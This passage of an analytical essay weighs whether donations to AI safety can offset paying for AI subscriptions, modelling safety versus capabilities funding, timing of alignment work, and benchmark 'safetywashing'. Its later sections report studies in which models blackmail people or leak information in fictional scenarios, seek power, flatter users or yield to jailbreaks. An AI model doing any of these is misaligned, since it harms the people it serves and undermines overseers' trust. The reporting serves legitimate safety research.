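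In the general model from the second section, if e_S is 0.3, a 32-fold increase in S lowers the hazard by 65 percent, and the first dollar of that increase does about 14 times as much as the average one. If e_C is 0.4, the next dollar of company spending does only 0.4 times as much harm as the average dollar. Correcting for both differences would reduce the offsetting donation by a factor of about 36, from 5.8 cents to less than a fifth of a cent. The exponents are only illustrative, but any model with diminishing returns on both sides would also lower the donation. The main exception is a problem like the vaccine example in the previous section, where small sums achieve almost nothing.

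Dickens also assumes that enough money would make AI safe, which he says is clearly false but useful for the calculation. He doubts that 100 times as much alignment research would be enough alone, so he includes policy work and projects that might get companies to spend $10 of their own money on safety for each dollar donated.

If there is any chance that no amount of money is enough, K is infinite in that case, which makes the mean donation infinite too. I think this is a good reason to drop K altogether. A subscriber only has to cancel the effect of one fee, not solve the whole problem. If safety funding has a 50 percent chance of being useless, its expected benefit halves and the donation only doubles.

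Safety work that backfires is a harder case. *Notes on risk compensation* describes how a lab might respond to better safety methods by taking more risk, which could cancel some or all of the benefit, or outweigh it. If the added risk outweighs the benefit, donating more to that work only increases the harm.

### Whether revenue raises spending

Dickens counts the capital that a higher valuation attracts but leaves out the fee itself, part of which the company can also spend after paying to serve the customer. If 50 cents of each dollar is left over, the extra spending rises from 88 cents to $1.38. A heavy user's fee may leave nothing over. One participant in *Boycott OpenAI* had heard that OpenAI sometimes loses money on the requests it serves, and another replied that the company wouldn't serve them unless it benefited overall. That argument is reasonable for customers as a group but weaker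 for an individual, because a company that charges everyone the same monthly price will lose money on some of them.

A subscription's effect on investors is probably larger than the effect of the cash itself. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* gives an example of a company whose 1-billion-dollar model earns 2 billion the following year, while the company spends 10 billion on training the next one. Revenue covers a fifth of the new training bill, and investors will pay the rest only if they believe in future revenue. A commenter in *Cancelling GPT subscription* describes the effect of subscribing as a small increase in OpenAI's real and perceived ability to make money, in proportion to its number of subscribers. Investors won't notice a single customer, but if they respond to every 100,000 new subscribers, each subscriber has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a response, so the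 expected effect is about the same as if investors responded to each subscriber individually.

More money also doesn't immediately create more chips. Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely reason for the tight supply of compute and the higher rental prices of 2026. In one deal, Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips) and part of a second one. This greatly increased the compute available to Anthropic, but xAI gave up the use of those chips. When supply is this tight, part of a subscriber's money goes to higher prices, and part moves compute from one company to another.

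An extra customer also takes up chips that the company could have used for research. During a severe shortage, a new subscription might slow research for a few months. But higher prices encourage suppliers to build more chips and data centres, so the shortage is a much better argument for a small effect on research this year than over five years.

### Better and worse donations

The commenter on Ladish's post who worried about individual subscribers also thought that a dollar-for-dollar donation was too small, because alignment research lacked ideas, talent and infrastructure more than money. A participant in *Cancelling GPT subscription* doubted that any donation could offset the harm, because Open Philanthropy already pays for the projects it considers good enough and small donors can only fund those it has turned down.

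This is too pessimistic as a general rule. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied to Ladish that his organisation was "funding constrained" and had not yet secured enough money to stay at its current size for the next couple of years. Charities have an interest in saying so, but salaries that aren't yet funded are a concrete use for a donation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches donation opportunities, also lists several groups that can use more money but can't accept it from Good Ventures, the largest funder and the source of most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

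He also thinks that few opportunities are a fifth as good as the best ones, because donors are badly informed. He and some friends have unpublished recommendations that he rates about four times as good as ordinary charities in the field. If the donation were four times as effective as the calculation assumes, it would fall from 5.8 cents to 1.4 cents per dollar, and if it were a fifth as effective, it would rise to 29 cents. A subscriber who relies on these ratings is mostly trusting his personal judgment.

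Political advocacy is the most commonly suggested way to beat the average. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that research charities are fairly well funded while lobbying groups are badly short of money, and that donors should switch even though gifts to lobbying groups are not tax-deductible in the United States. Dickens also favours policy and advocacy in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). A shortage of money is a good reason to expect an extra dollar to have a large effect if the work succeeds, but the results are harder to predict because a lobbying campaign can fail completely or produce a bad law.

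### Paying a more careful company

Several people in *Boycott OpenAI* moved from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude because they trusted Anthropic more. *Boycott OpenAI* calls Anthropic "a good deal more ethical", but says the evidence is too weak to support a stronger claim. Someone who would buy a subscription anyway needs to compare what the two companies do with the same dollar, while someone who would otherwise buy nothing needs to know whether Anthropic's growth lowers risk at all.

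In this second case, the ratio model implies that a company's growth lowers risk if it raises S by a larger percentage than it raises C. Suppose 60 percent of Anthropic's spending goes to compute, half of that to research, and 6 percent of the research compute to safety, as in its one-week estimate. An extra 1 billion dollars of spending then includes 18 million for safety. If S includes outside funders and Anthropic, or 1.1 billion in total, S rises by 1.6 percent and C by 0.4 percent, so risk falls unless e_C is more than about four times e_S. If the other four companies also devote 6 percent of their research compute to safety, the same 18 million raises S by slightly less than 0.4 percent, and Anthropic's growth has almost no effect on the ratio.

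The calculation holds only if new revenue is divided the same way as existing spending. Dickens sees no strong reason to expect that more revenue would increase total spending on alignment. He thinks speeding up Anthropic is probably bad, though he isn't confident. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on Ladish's post *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* suggested that steady income from customers might make a company less reckless than short-term venture funding does. This could be true of a company that used the income to raise less from investors, but AI companies have used their growing revenue to raise more.

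The commenter who suggested the equal-percentage rule also proposed that companies let subscribers direct their fees to safety research, which could remove much of this doubt. Suppose Anthropic did this without cutting the rest of its safety budget. Each dollar in fees would add 1 dollar to S and, through the company's valuation, about 88 cents to C. In percentage terms, S would grow about 260 times as much as C, so the subscription would lower risk even if e_C were 100 times e_S.

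## Timing: whether safety work is finished before dangerous capability arrives

The calculations so far have compared a dollar of safety funding with a dollar of capabilities funding at a single moment. But a safety method that researchers finish in 2032 does little good if they needed it for a system a company built in 2030. Extra capabilities funding can therefore do harm by making a dangerous system arrive sooner, even if it doesn't make the system more dangerous.

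In this section, S covers all safety spenders, and C covers research and training but not serving customers.

### A model with two thresholds

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In an online discussion about when alignment researchers should keep their results private, one participant proposed a simple model of the timing problem. In this model, powerful AI arrives once the world has done a fixed amount of capabilities work, and it is safe only if the world has also done a fixed amount of alignment work by then.

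Write M for the alignment work still needed, N for the capabilities work still needed, and R for the units of alignment work the world does per unit of capabilities work. The world will do R × N units of alignment work before AI arrives, so AI is safe if:

R × N ≥ M

Now suppose a project adds a units of alignment work and c units of capabilities work to what the world would have done anyway. The rest of the world has only N − c units of capabilities work left to do, and it does R × (N − c) units of alignment work in that time. Including the project, the total is:

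R × (N − c) + a = R × N + (a − R × c)

The project helps if the last bracket is positive, which means:

a/c > R

The project's ratio of alignment to capabilities work has to be higher than the world's, because its capabilities work makes AI arrive sooner and the world loses the alignment work it would have done in the extra time.

For example, suppose 100 units of alignment work remain and the world does 10 a year, while 1,000 units of capabilities work remain and the world does 100 a year. Both take 10 years. A project then adds 1 unit of alignment work and 5 of capabilities work, so its ratio of alignment to capabilities work is 0.2, compared with the world's 0.1. The remaining alignment work now takes 9.9 years and the remaining capabilities work 9.95, so alignment is finished about 18 days before AI arrives. If the project added 20 units of capabilities work instead of 5, AI would arrive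 about 36 days before alignment was finished.

A small safety project changes the outcome only if the work done in time would otherwise fall just short of what alignment needs. If alignment needs 300 units of work and the project raises the amount done in time from 100 to 100.5, AI is still unsafe. But nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so the project's value is a small increase in the probability of finishing in time. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units, the extra half unit raises that probability by 0.05 percentage points.

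A safety donation that doesn't advance capabilities has a c of zero, so in this model it either helps or makes no difference. If each dollar on a given side always buys the same amount of work, it takes S/C dollars of safety funding to offset one more dollar of capabilities funding, as in the ratio model.

### Fractions of the remaining work

Another participant suggested comparing the fraction of the remaining alignment work that a project does with the fraction of the remaining capabilities work. On this rule, the project helps if:

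a/M > c/N

In the example, the project does 1 percent of the remaining alignment work and 0.5 percent of the remaining capabilities work, so the conclusion is the same. The two rules always agree when alignment and capabilities work would finish at about the same time, because M/N then equals R and each inequality is a rearrangement of the other.

Otherwise they can disagree. If alignment needs 300 units, the same project does only 0.33 percent of the remaining alignment work, which is less than 0.5 percent, so it fails the fraction rule while still passing the ratio rule. The right rule depends on what a person is unsure about:

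- Someone who is confident about the world's future ratio, but not about how hard alignment is, should use the ratio rule. The project lets the world solve a problem of 100.5 units instead of 100.
- Someone who is confident that alignment needs 300 units, but not about the future ratio, should use the fraction rule. Without the project, the world needs a ratio of 0.3 to finish in time. With it, the world needs 299/995, which is slightly more.

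The second result is easier to see in terms of time. A world with a ratio of 0.3 does 30 units of alignment work a year. The project brings AI forward by 18 days, so that world loses 1.5 units of alignment work and gains only 1 unit from the project. A funder who expects safety work to expand greatly in the last years before powerful AI should therefore be stricter about projects that also advance capabilities.

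### Objections to counting units

One participant in the discussion rejected "just" increasing the ratio, because a better ratio may still not be enough for survival. That is right. If alignment needs 300 units, raising the world's ratio from 0.1 to 0.15 leaves it far short. This is a reason not to rely on the ratio alone, but a project can be worth funding even if it isn't sufficient. The participant who proposed the fraction rule replied that alignment would finish first if all research did a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work. They accepted that this won't happen, because plenty of research advances only capabilities.

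A more serious problem is that the model assumes progress adds up in units, which the participant who proposed it called dubious. Ten teams may spend years on a method that turns out not to work, and a single later idea may make most of their results unnecessary. Others said addition would be reasonable if each piece of research brought the finish forward by about the same time whatever other researchers did, if projects had independent chances of success, or if the problem consisted of separate obstacles, where solving one helped little with the next. The last condition seems the most plausible for alignment, but it also means that researchers could overcome nine obstacles out of ten and still not have made AI safe.

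Pessimists have a different reason to distrust the ratio. Someone who thinks ordinary alignment research has almost no chance of success has to hope for something unexpected, which becomes more likely with time. The same participant pointed out that such a person should want to delay all research as long as possible. They might make an exception for research that persuades the world to take the danger seriously.

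In the example, suppose an unexpected rescue has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year. Bringing AI forward by 18 days then lowers the chance of a rescue by about 0.05 percentage points, which roughly cancels the project's benefit if M is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 units. If M could be anywhere up to 10,000, the benefit is a tenth as large and the project does more harm than good, even though its ratio is twice the world's. So the pessimist's argument is sound, but it requires a rescue to be reasonably likely compared with success through research.

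The model also treats every year as equally useful. A participant in the same discussion assumed that 95 percent of alignment progress will happen in the short interval between almost general and fully general AI. If so, lengthening this interval from 2 years to 8 would give researchers four times as long for nearly all of their work, whereas a delay today would achieve little. The participant used this to defend capabilities research, arguing that visible neglect of safety would frighten governments into imposing the longer interval. This second argument is much weaker, since governments might just as easily not react.

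### When both budgets grow

Doubling both budgets leaves risk unchanged in the ratio model and raises it in the difference model, but neither model accounts for timing. In the threshold example, suppose doubling S and C doubles the work done each year on each side. AI arrival and alignment then both take 5 years instead of 10, so they still finish at the same time. If money buys all safety progress and returns are the same on both sides, S/C determines whether AI will be safe, and the absolute level of C determines only when it arrives.

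Unequal returns to funding change this result. If capabilities work grows with the square root of its funding but safety work grows only with the 0.3 power of its funding, doubling both budgets means that AI arrives after 7.1 years, while alignment takes 8.1 years.

Steady growth gives similar results. If work on both sides starts at the same levels as in the example and grows by 70 percent a year, AI arrives after about 3.5 years, with all 100 units of alignment work done. If alignment work instead grows by only 30 percent a year, just 57 units are done by then.

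This also changes the ratio that a project must exceed. A project removes time from the end of the period, so the relevant R is the world's ratio of safety to capabilities work just before AI arrives. If capabilities work grows by 70 percent and safety work by 30 percent, that ratio is about 0.04 instead of today's 0.1. A project can therefore do more capabilities work per unit of safety work and still help, if the forecast of slow growth in safety work is right.

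Some safety progress may need calendar time as well as money. It takes years to train researchers, to observe how systems behave in use, and to write and enforce regulations. Suppose money buys 5 of the 10 units of alignment work done each year, and the other 5 come with time. Doubling both budgets then produces 15 units a year for 5 years, or 75 of the 100 units needed. Halving both budgets produces 7.5 units a year for 20 years, or 150 units, which is more than enough. S/C is the same in all three cases, so here the absolute level of C matters a great deal.

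If C doubles, the world has to do 20 units of safety work a year to finish in time. Funding has to pay for 15 of them, so S has to triple. If C quadruples, S has to grow sevenfold. And if some necessary experiment takes 6 years whatever its budget, no amount of safety funding can get the work finished in time once C has doubled.

Capabilities research may have similar delays. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *philip trammell*, a profile of the economist Philip Trammell, describes his work on how far research depends on experiments that must be run one after another. If half of capabilities progress also comes with time, doubling C raises that progress only from 100 units a year to 150. AI then arrives after 6.7 years, just as alignment is finished at 15 units a year. Growth in both budgets is therefore harmful in this model only if safety depends on calendar time more than capabilities do.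 That seems likely for regulation and for long trials of deployed systems, but less likely for laboratory research, where safety and capabilities researchers use much the same methods.

Doubling a company's resources may also change how it divides them, so someone who forecasts growth in total AI spending cannot assume that S and C will grow by the same percentage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence forward, but raise the risk of doom only on one side of a critical market size and lower it on the other. Above that size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

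### State risk and step risk

In Gan's model, danger builds up as AI advances, whereas in the threshold model it all comes at the moment AI arrives. Gan attributes state risk to the repeated opportunities an AI system in use has to act against its developers' intentions or be misused, and step risk to the training of stronger systems, which is dangerous in itself. Slower research therefore adds state risk but leaves step risk unchanged, and it gives safety knowledge more time to grow before AI reaches each level of capability.

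To see how these effects combine, suppose that the hazard at each level of capability is inversely proportional to the safety work done from now until the world reaches that level. Cumulative hazard H starts at 0.3, which means a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. The safety and capabilities budgets then both double, and the world reaches each level in half the time.

| Kind of risk | Source of safety progress | H after both budgets double | Chance of catastrophe |
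|---|---|---|---|
| State | Money only | 0.15 | 14% |
| State | Half money, half calendar time | 0.20 | 18% |
| Step | Money only | 0.30 | 26% |
| Step | Half money, half calendar time | 0.40 | 33% |

Knowing the ratio of safety funding to capabilities funding (S/C) is enough only if the danger is step risk, meaning risk from each advance in capabilities, and all safety progress depends on funding. In that case, if both budgets grow by the same proportion, the world takes the same dangerous steps with the same safety knowledge, but sooner.

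If the danger is state risk, raising C lowers the total hazard H as long as S keeps pace, because the world has the same safety knowledge at each capability level but spends half as long there. If half of safety progress needs calendar time, the world reaches each level with only 75 percent of that knowledge, so the hazard at each level is a third higher. H still falls, because the shorter exposure outweighs the higher hazard. In this example, H would rise if 1 percent more knowledge lowered the hazard by more than about 2.4 percent.

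If each step in capabilities carries a fixed risk, and safety knowledge depends partly on calendar time, a higher absolute level of C instead raises risk. Faster growth doesn't reduce risk by shortening exposure, and the world knows less when it takes each step.

The results for state risk also require the danger to end, as it does in Gan's model. If the most capable systems stay dangerous, reaching them sooner means living with them for longer. The same problem arises when estimating the chance of catastrophe before a fixed date, such as 2040, because faster development puts more years of advanced AI before that date.

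### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the same question for technology as a whole. The hazard rate λ depends on the level of technology, A, and they add it up in two equivalent ways:

H = ∫ λ(A) dt = ∫ λ(A)/(speed at A) dA

The first integral adds up danger over years. The second adds it up over levels of technology and divides by the speed of progress, so moving through a level faster reduces the danger people face there. A sudden jump forward by ten years removes ten years of danger from the total, H. The hazard rate may rise right after the jump, so people alive at the time may think it was a mistake, even though H has fallen.

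Stopping forever has the opposite effect, because a hazard rate that never falls eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world returned to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's at first, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Faster progress helps only if advanced technology becomes safe quickly enough that H is finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at most speeds of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety to improve because, under good policy, richer societies give up more consumption for it. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" because economists have described a similar one for pollution.

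Their simulation assumes that technology grows by 2 percent a year and that today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping forward by ten years raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for such a large acceleration. Some of the inputs are standard economic estimates and others were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the size of the gain is only illustrative.

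Faster progress can also raise risk if safety work doesn't speed up along with capabilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, t is time in years, and dividing by (1 + t)² represents the improving safety measures. We multiply this rate by 0.1 to keep the numbers moderate. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, then H, the hazard rate summed over all time, is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In the first ten years alone, the faster growth raises the probability of catastrophe from 13 to 37 percent.

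Clancy describes how this could happen in biology. Suppose a philanthropist's grants make academic science more productive, so that people can engineer deadly viruses sooner. The best defences might come from AI, which companies develop mostly outside academic science. The grants would then do little to speed up those defences, and people could face the viruses without them.

This condition greatly limits what the argument implies about AI funding. As Gan notes, the 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper treats technology as one-dimensional and studies how fast it advances, whereas choosing between safety and capabilities changes the direction of technology. A rise in C alone is an uneven acceleration, and so is an equal percentage rise in S and C if part of safety progress depends on elapsed time rather than funding.

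The argument also depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments fall far short of the best response. According to *Summary*, a forum post about one of his papers, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger, while the most worrying risks probably come from growth in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model avoids this criticism. It does make the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still relies on richer societies choosing to spend more on safety.

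They also consider step risk, which they call transition risk. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Moving faster also shortens the time spent on each stretch of technology, so the total danger over that stretch is proportional to:

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed does not affect H, as with Gan's step risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles H, because dangerous experiments are riskier when scientists run them at the same time. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers H by 29 percent.

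Good policy makes faster progress safer here too. Once society has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers H as long as ζ is below:

1 + β/(γ − 1)

β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when society consumes 1 percent less of its potential, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects people from any number of biological experiments, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Developers can share a training method, but evaluators must test each new model separately.

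In the abstract of the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, adds that the safest rate may be finite if simultaneous experiments are especially dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

2PM infers that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but this doesn't follow. Suppose ζ is 2 and, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.05 to H and step risk contributes 0.2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk and halves the step risk, so each contributes 0.1 and H falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Halving the speed again brings H back to 0.25, and stopping completely makes H infinite. In this example the safest speed is half of today's. A positive safest speed means that permanent stagnation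 isn't the safest option, but leaves open whether AI companies are now moving too fast.

A temporary delay also adds much less risk than a permanent stop. At the simulation's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, ten more years with existing technology add about 0.01 to H. If AI's step risk would otherwise contribute 0.3, the delay lowers H overall as long as the extra safety work reduces that contribution by more than about 3 percent. This assumes that the delay comes before AI systems are dangerous to keep running, since after that point their state risk builds up as well.

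Delaying superintelligent AI also becomes riskier if other technologies keep advancing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) names synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons as the largest sources of existential risk after superintelligent AI, and expects an aligned superintelligence to help humanity survive them. If they added 1 percent a year to the hazard during a ten-year delay, AI risk would have to fall by more than a third to compensate. The paper therefore recommends slowing those technologies too, so that researchers have more time for alignment without increasing other risks.

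## Spending that advances both safety and capabilities

The calculations so far have mostly counted each dollar as either safety or capabilities spending, but a lot of spending advances both. Some graduates of a safety research fellowship may join capabilities teams, and a training method that stops a chatbot from insulting people also makes the chatbot easier to sell. Here S is safety spending from all sources, and C is capabilities spending on research and training, excluding the cost of serving customers.

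### A test for mixed projects

Suppose a project raises the world's safety work by s percent and its capabilities work by c percent, compared with what would have happened without it. In the general model, the first effect lowers the hazard by about e_S · s percent and the second raises it by about e_C · c percent. For small changes, the project therefore lowers risk if:

e_S · s > e_C · c

If the two elasticities are equal, this is the ratio rule from the previous section, written in percentages.

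The test is easy to pass because the safety field is small. If S is $1.1 billion and C is $75 billion, two of the estimates for 2026, a $1 million grant for safety work of average quality raises S by 0.09 percent. With e_S at 0.3 and e_C at 0.4, the grant lowers risk unless it also produces capabilities progress that would have cost the companies more than about $51 million. Under the difference model, the limit is only $1 million.

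A single idea can exceed even the higher limit, because every company can use it in every model it trains. A method that makes research compute 1 percent more productive across the industry is worth about $750 million a year to capabilities research, even if a small team found it in a few months. To offset this, the method would have to improve safety as much as $15 million a year of ordinary safety funding does. A project's budget is therefore a poor guide to c.

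### Training researchers

The MATS fellowship places about 120 people per round with mentors in AI safety. In an online discussion, some participants worried that such programmes also supply researchers to capabilities teams. One participant replied that an extra researcher adds more to safety because it is the smaller field, an argument they credited to Ryan Kidd of MATS. They imagined a programme that sends 500 more people to each field in a world with 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers.

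There are then 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is a large gain for safety under the ratio model. The difference stays at 9,000, so the difference model implies no change. In the general model, with researchers standing in for funding, safety grows by 50 percent and capabilities by 5 percent. Risk falls if:

1.5^(e_S) > 1.05^(e_C)

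e_C/e_S < ln 1.5 / ln 1.05 ≈ 8.3

Dividing 50 by 5 would give a limit of 10, which is too high because 50 percent is too large a change for that approximation. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.3, the hazard falls by about 10 percent. The argument also holds with a lot of spillover. If each of the 500 new safety researchers advanced capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does, C would grow by 10 percent, and the limit would still be about 4.3.

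The participant thought an even split was very pessimistic, and the available data support this. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of these, 49 percent worked on AI alignment or control, 29 percent did independent alignment research, and one person (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities. An erratum describes the jobs of three alumni in the capabilities category, two of whom responded too late to be included in the statistics. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and one of them combined this with alignment work. The third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not count as capabilities work.

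MATS announced in 2026 that it had trained more than 500 researchers, and that 80 percent of those who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. Even if the other 20 percent all worked on capabilities, 500 graduates would add 400 people to safety and 100 to capabilities. In the invented world above, this would reduce risk unless e_C were more than about 34 times e_S. Risk would also fall under the difference model, because the gap between the number of capabilities and safety researchers would shrink from 9,000 to 8,700.

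People who left the field may be less likely to answer the survey, which could bias the results. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, warns that its sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. A bigger problem is that career data don't show what people would have done without the programme. If most of the safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, while the capabilities researchers got their jobs because of the programme, the data greatly overstate s but not c.

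A few unusual careers could also outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Another participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of efforts to build up the AI safety community, and that those efforts have probably done more harm than good if the companies count. Others replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes, which grew out of the same efforts. This is fair, but whether the efforts have done more good than harm then depends on a handful of events and can't be determined from employment percentages.

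### The safety-capabilities balance

Researchers can also examine the work itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways to improve an existing model, one that raises only its score on a safety measure and one that also makes it more capable. They call the extra capability a "capabilities externality" and regard its effect on overall safety as unclear, because a more capable model may avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

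They ask researchers to measure how each new method affects both a safety score and general capabilities, and to show that it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system recognises inputs unlike those in its training data. Image models get better at this as they get more accurate, so a higher score alone isn't evidence of a contribution to safety. Some methods meet the standard because they improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy.

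They suggest that more cautious researchers should try to avoid advancing general capabilities at all. This is much stricter than the two-sided test. A $1 million grant with a capabilities by-product worth $20 million passes the test with the inputs above, but fails the strict standard. The advantage of the strict standard is that if c is zero, the project's effect doesn't depend on e_C/e_S, which nobody has measured. But funders who applied it would reject projects whose benefits are much larger than their side effects.

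Applying either standard requires a safety score that measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks met this condition. They calculated one capabilities score for each of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants), using 12 capabilities benchmarks that covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among chat models. They then checked whether the models that ranked higher on this score also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

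A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed. The results for chat models include:

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
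| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

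For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of research subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

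These results show that a safety score can rise even if s is zero. They don't show that safety researchers who work on TruthfulQA also advance capabilities, since a researcher could keep the model fixed and change only how it handles misconceptions. Ren and colleagues considered a rule requiring this too weak, because researchers have ignored similar rules before. They also argued that safety researchers should leave problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will remain, which is good advice if larger models solve the problems before anyone needs the solutions.

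Those models are all old now, and later work has mostly looked at how models behave rather than what they know. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that the most capable models often had lower safety scores in tests on biological hazards. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency to take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of overall quality. Deciding what a safety score should measure is part of the difficulty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 was too weak to do.

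In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated at only 0.16 with that test. The main score also rewards bad judgment, since a program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 real models.

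For loss of control, their most relevant result comes from fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge tended to do these things more often, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding them across 21 models. This is weak evidence, and such correlations can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and recognising harmless records in their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 with 20 models.

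It's also unclear whether a single safety score is possible. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on others. But Wang and colleagues found that their benchmarks ranked the same models quite differently. The tests in *Pressure Reveals Character* share a design, which may explain some of the agreement between them. Until researchers resolve this, a funder who wants to estimate s should ask for several safety measures that correlate weakly with capability.

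### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may have sped up capabilities. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first model to give answers people like. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited this kind of training as an example of a capabilities externality, because users prefer smarter models.

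In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his years of work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that companies could have obtained most of the commercial benefit by training models on examples of good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable enough. He guessed that his own contribution had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He also thought safety researchers needed a working version of this simple method before they could study its failures or build better methods. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, rely on many of the same components.

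A commenter on the essay thought this was far too low. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and the commenter saw RLHF as almost the only important difference between it and GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling. They estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had a convenient interface, was easy for the public to try and used a better underlying model. He added that people had failed to notice how much language models had improved, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

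They tried to settle the question by comparing two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen results that showed a real but modest difference. Others replied that average quality was the wrong measure, because a company mainly needs to prevent the rare answers that would embarrass it. The commenter later pointed to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had reportedly been trained without RLHF. But the claim about its training was partly a guess, and another participant thought Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly.

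Christiano and the commenter disagreed mainly about what would have happened without safety researchers. The commenter noted that Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI, was the only other company to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the team that built ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter answered that the team's leader also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI.

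Their estimates of the delay were closer than a reader might expect from their argument. Christiano thought that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks for the extra investment and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF.

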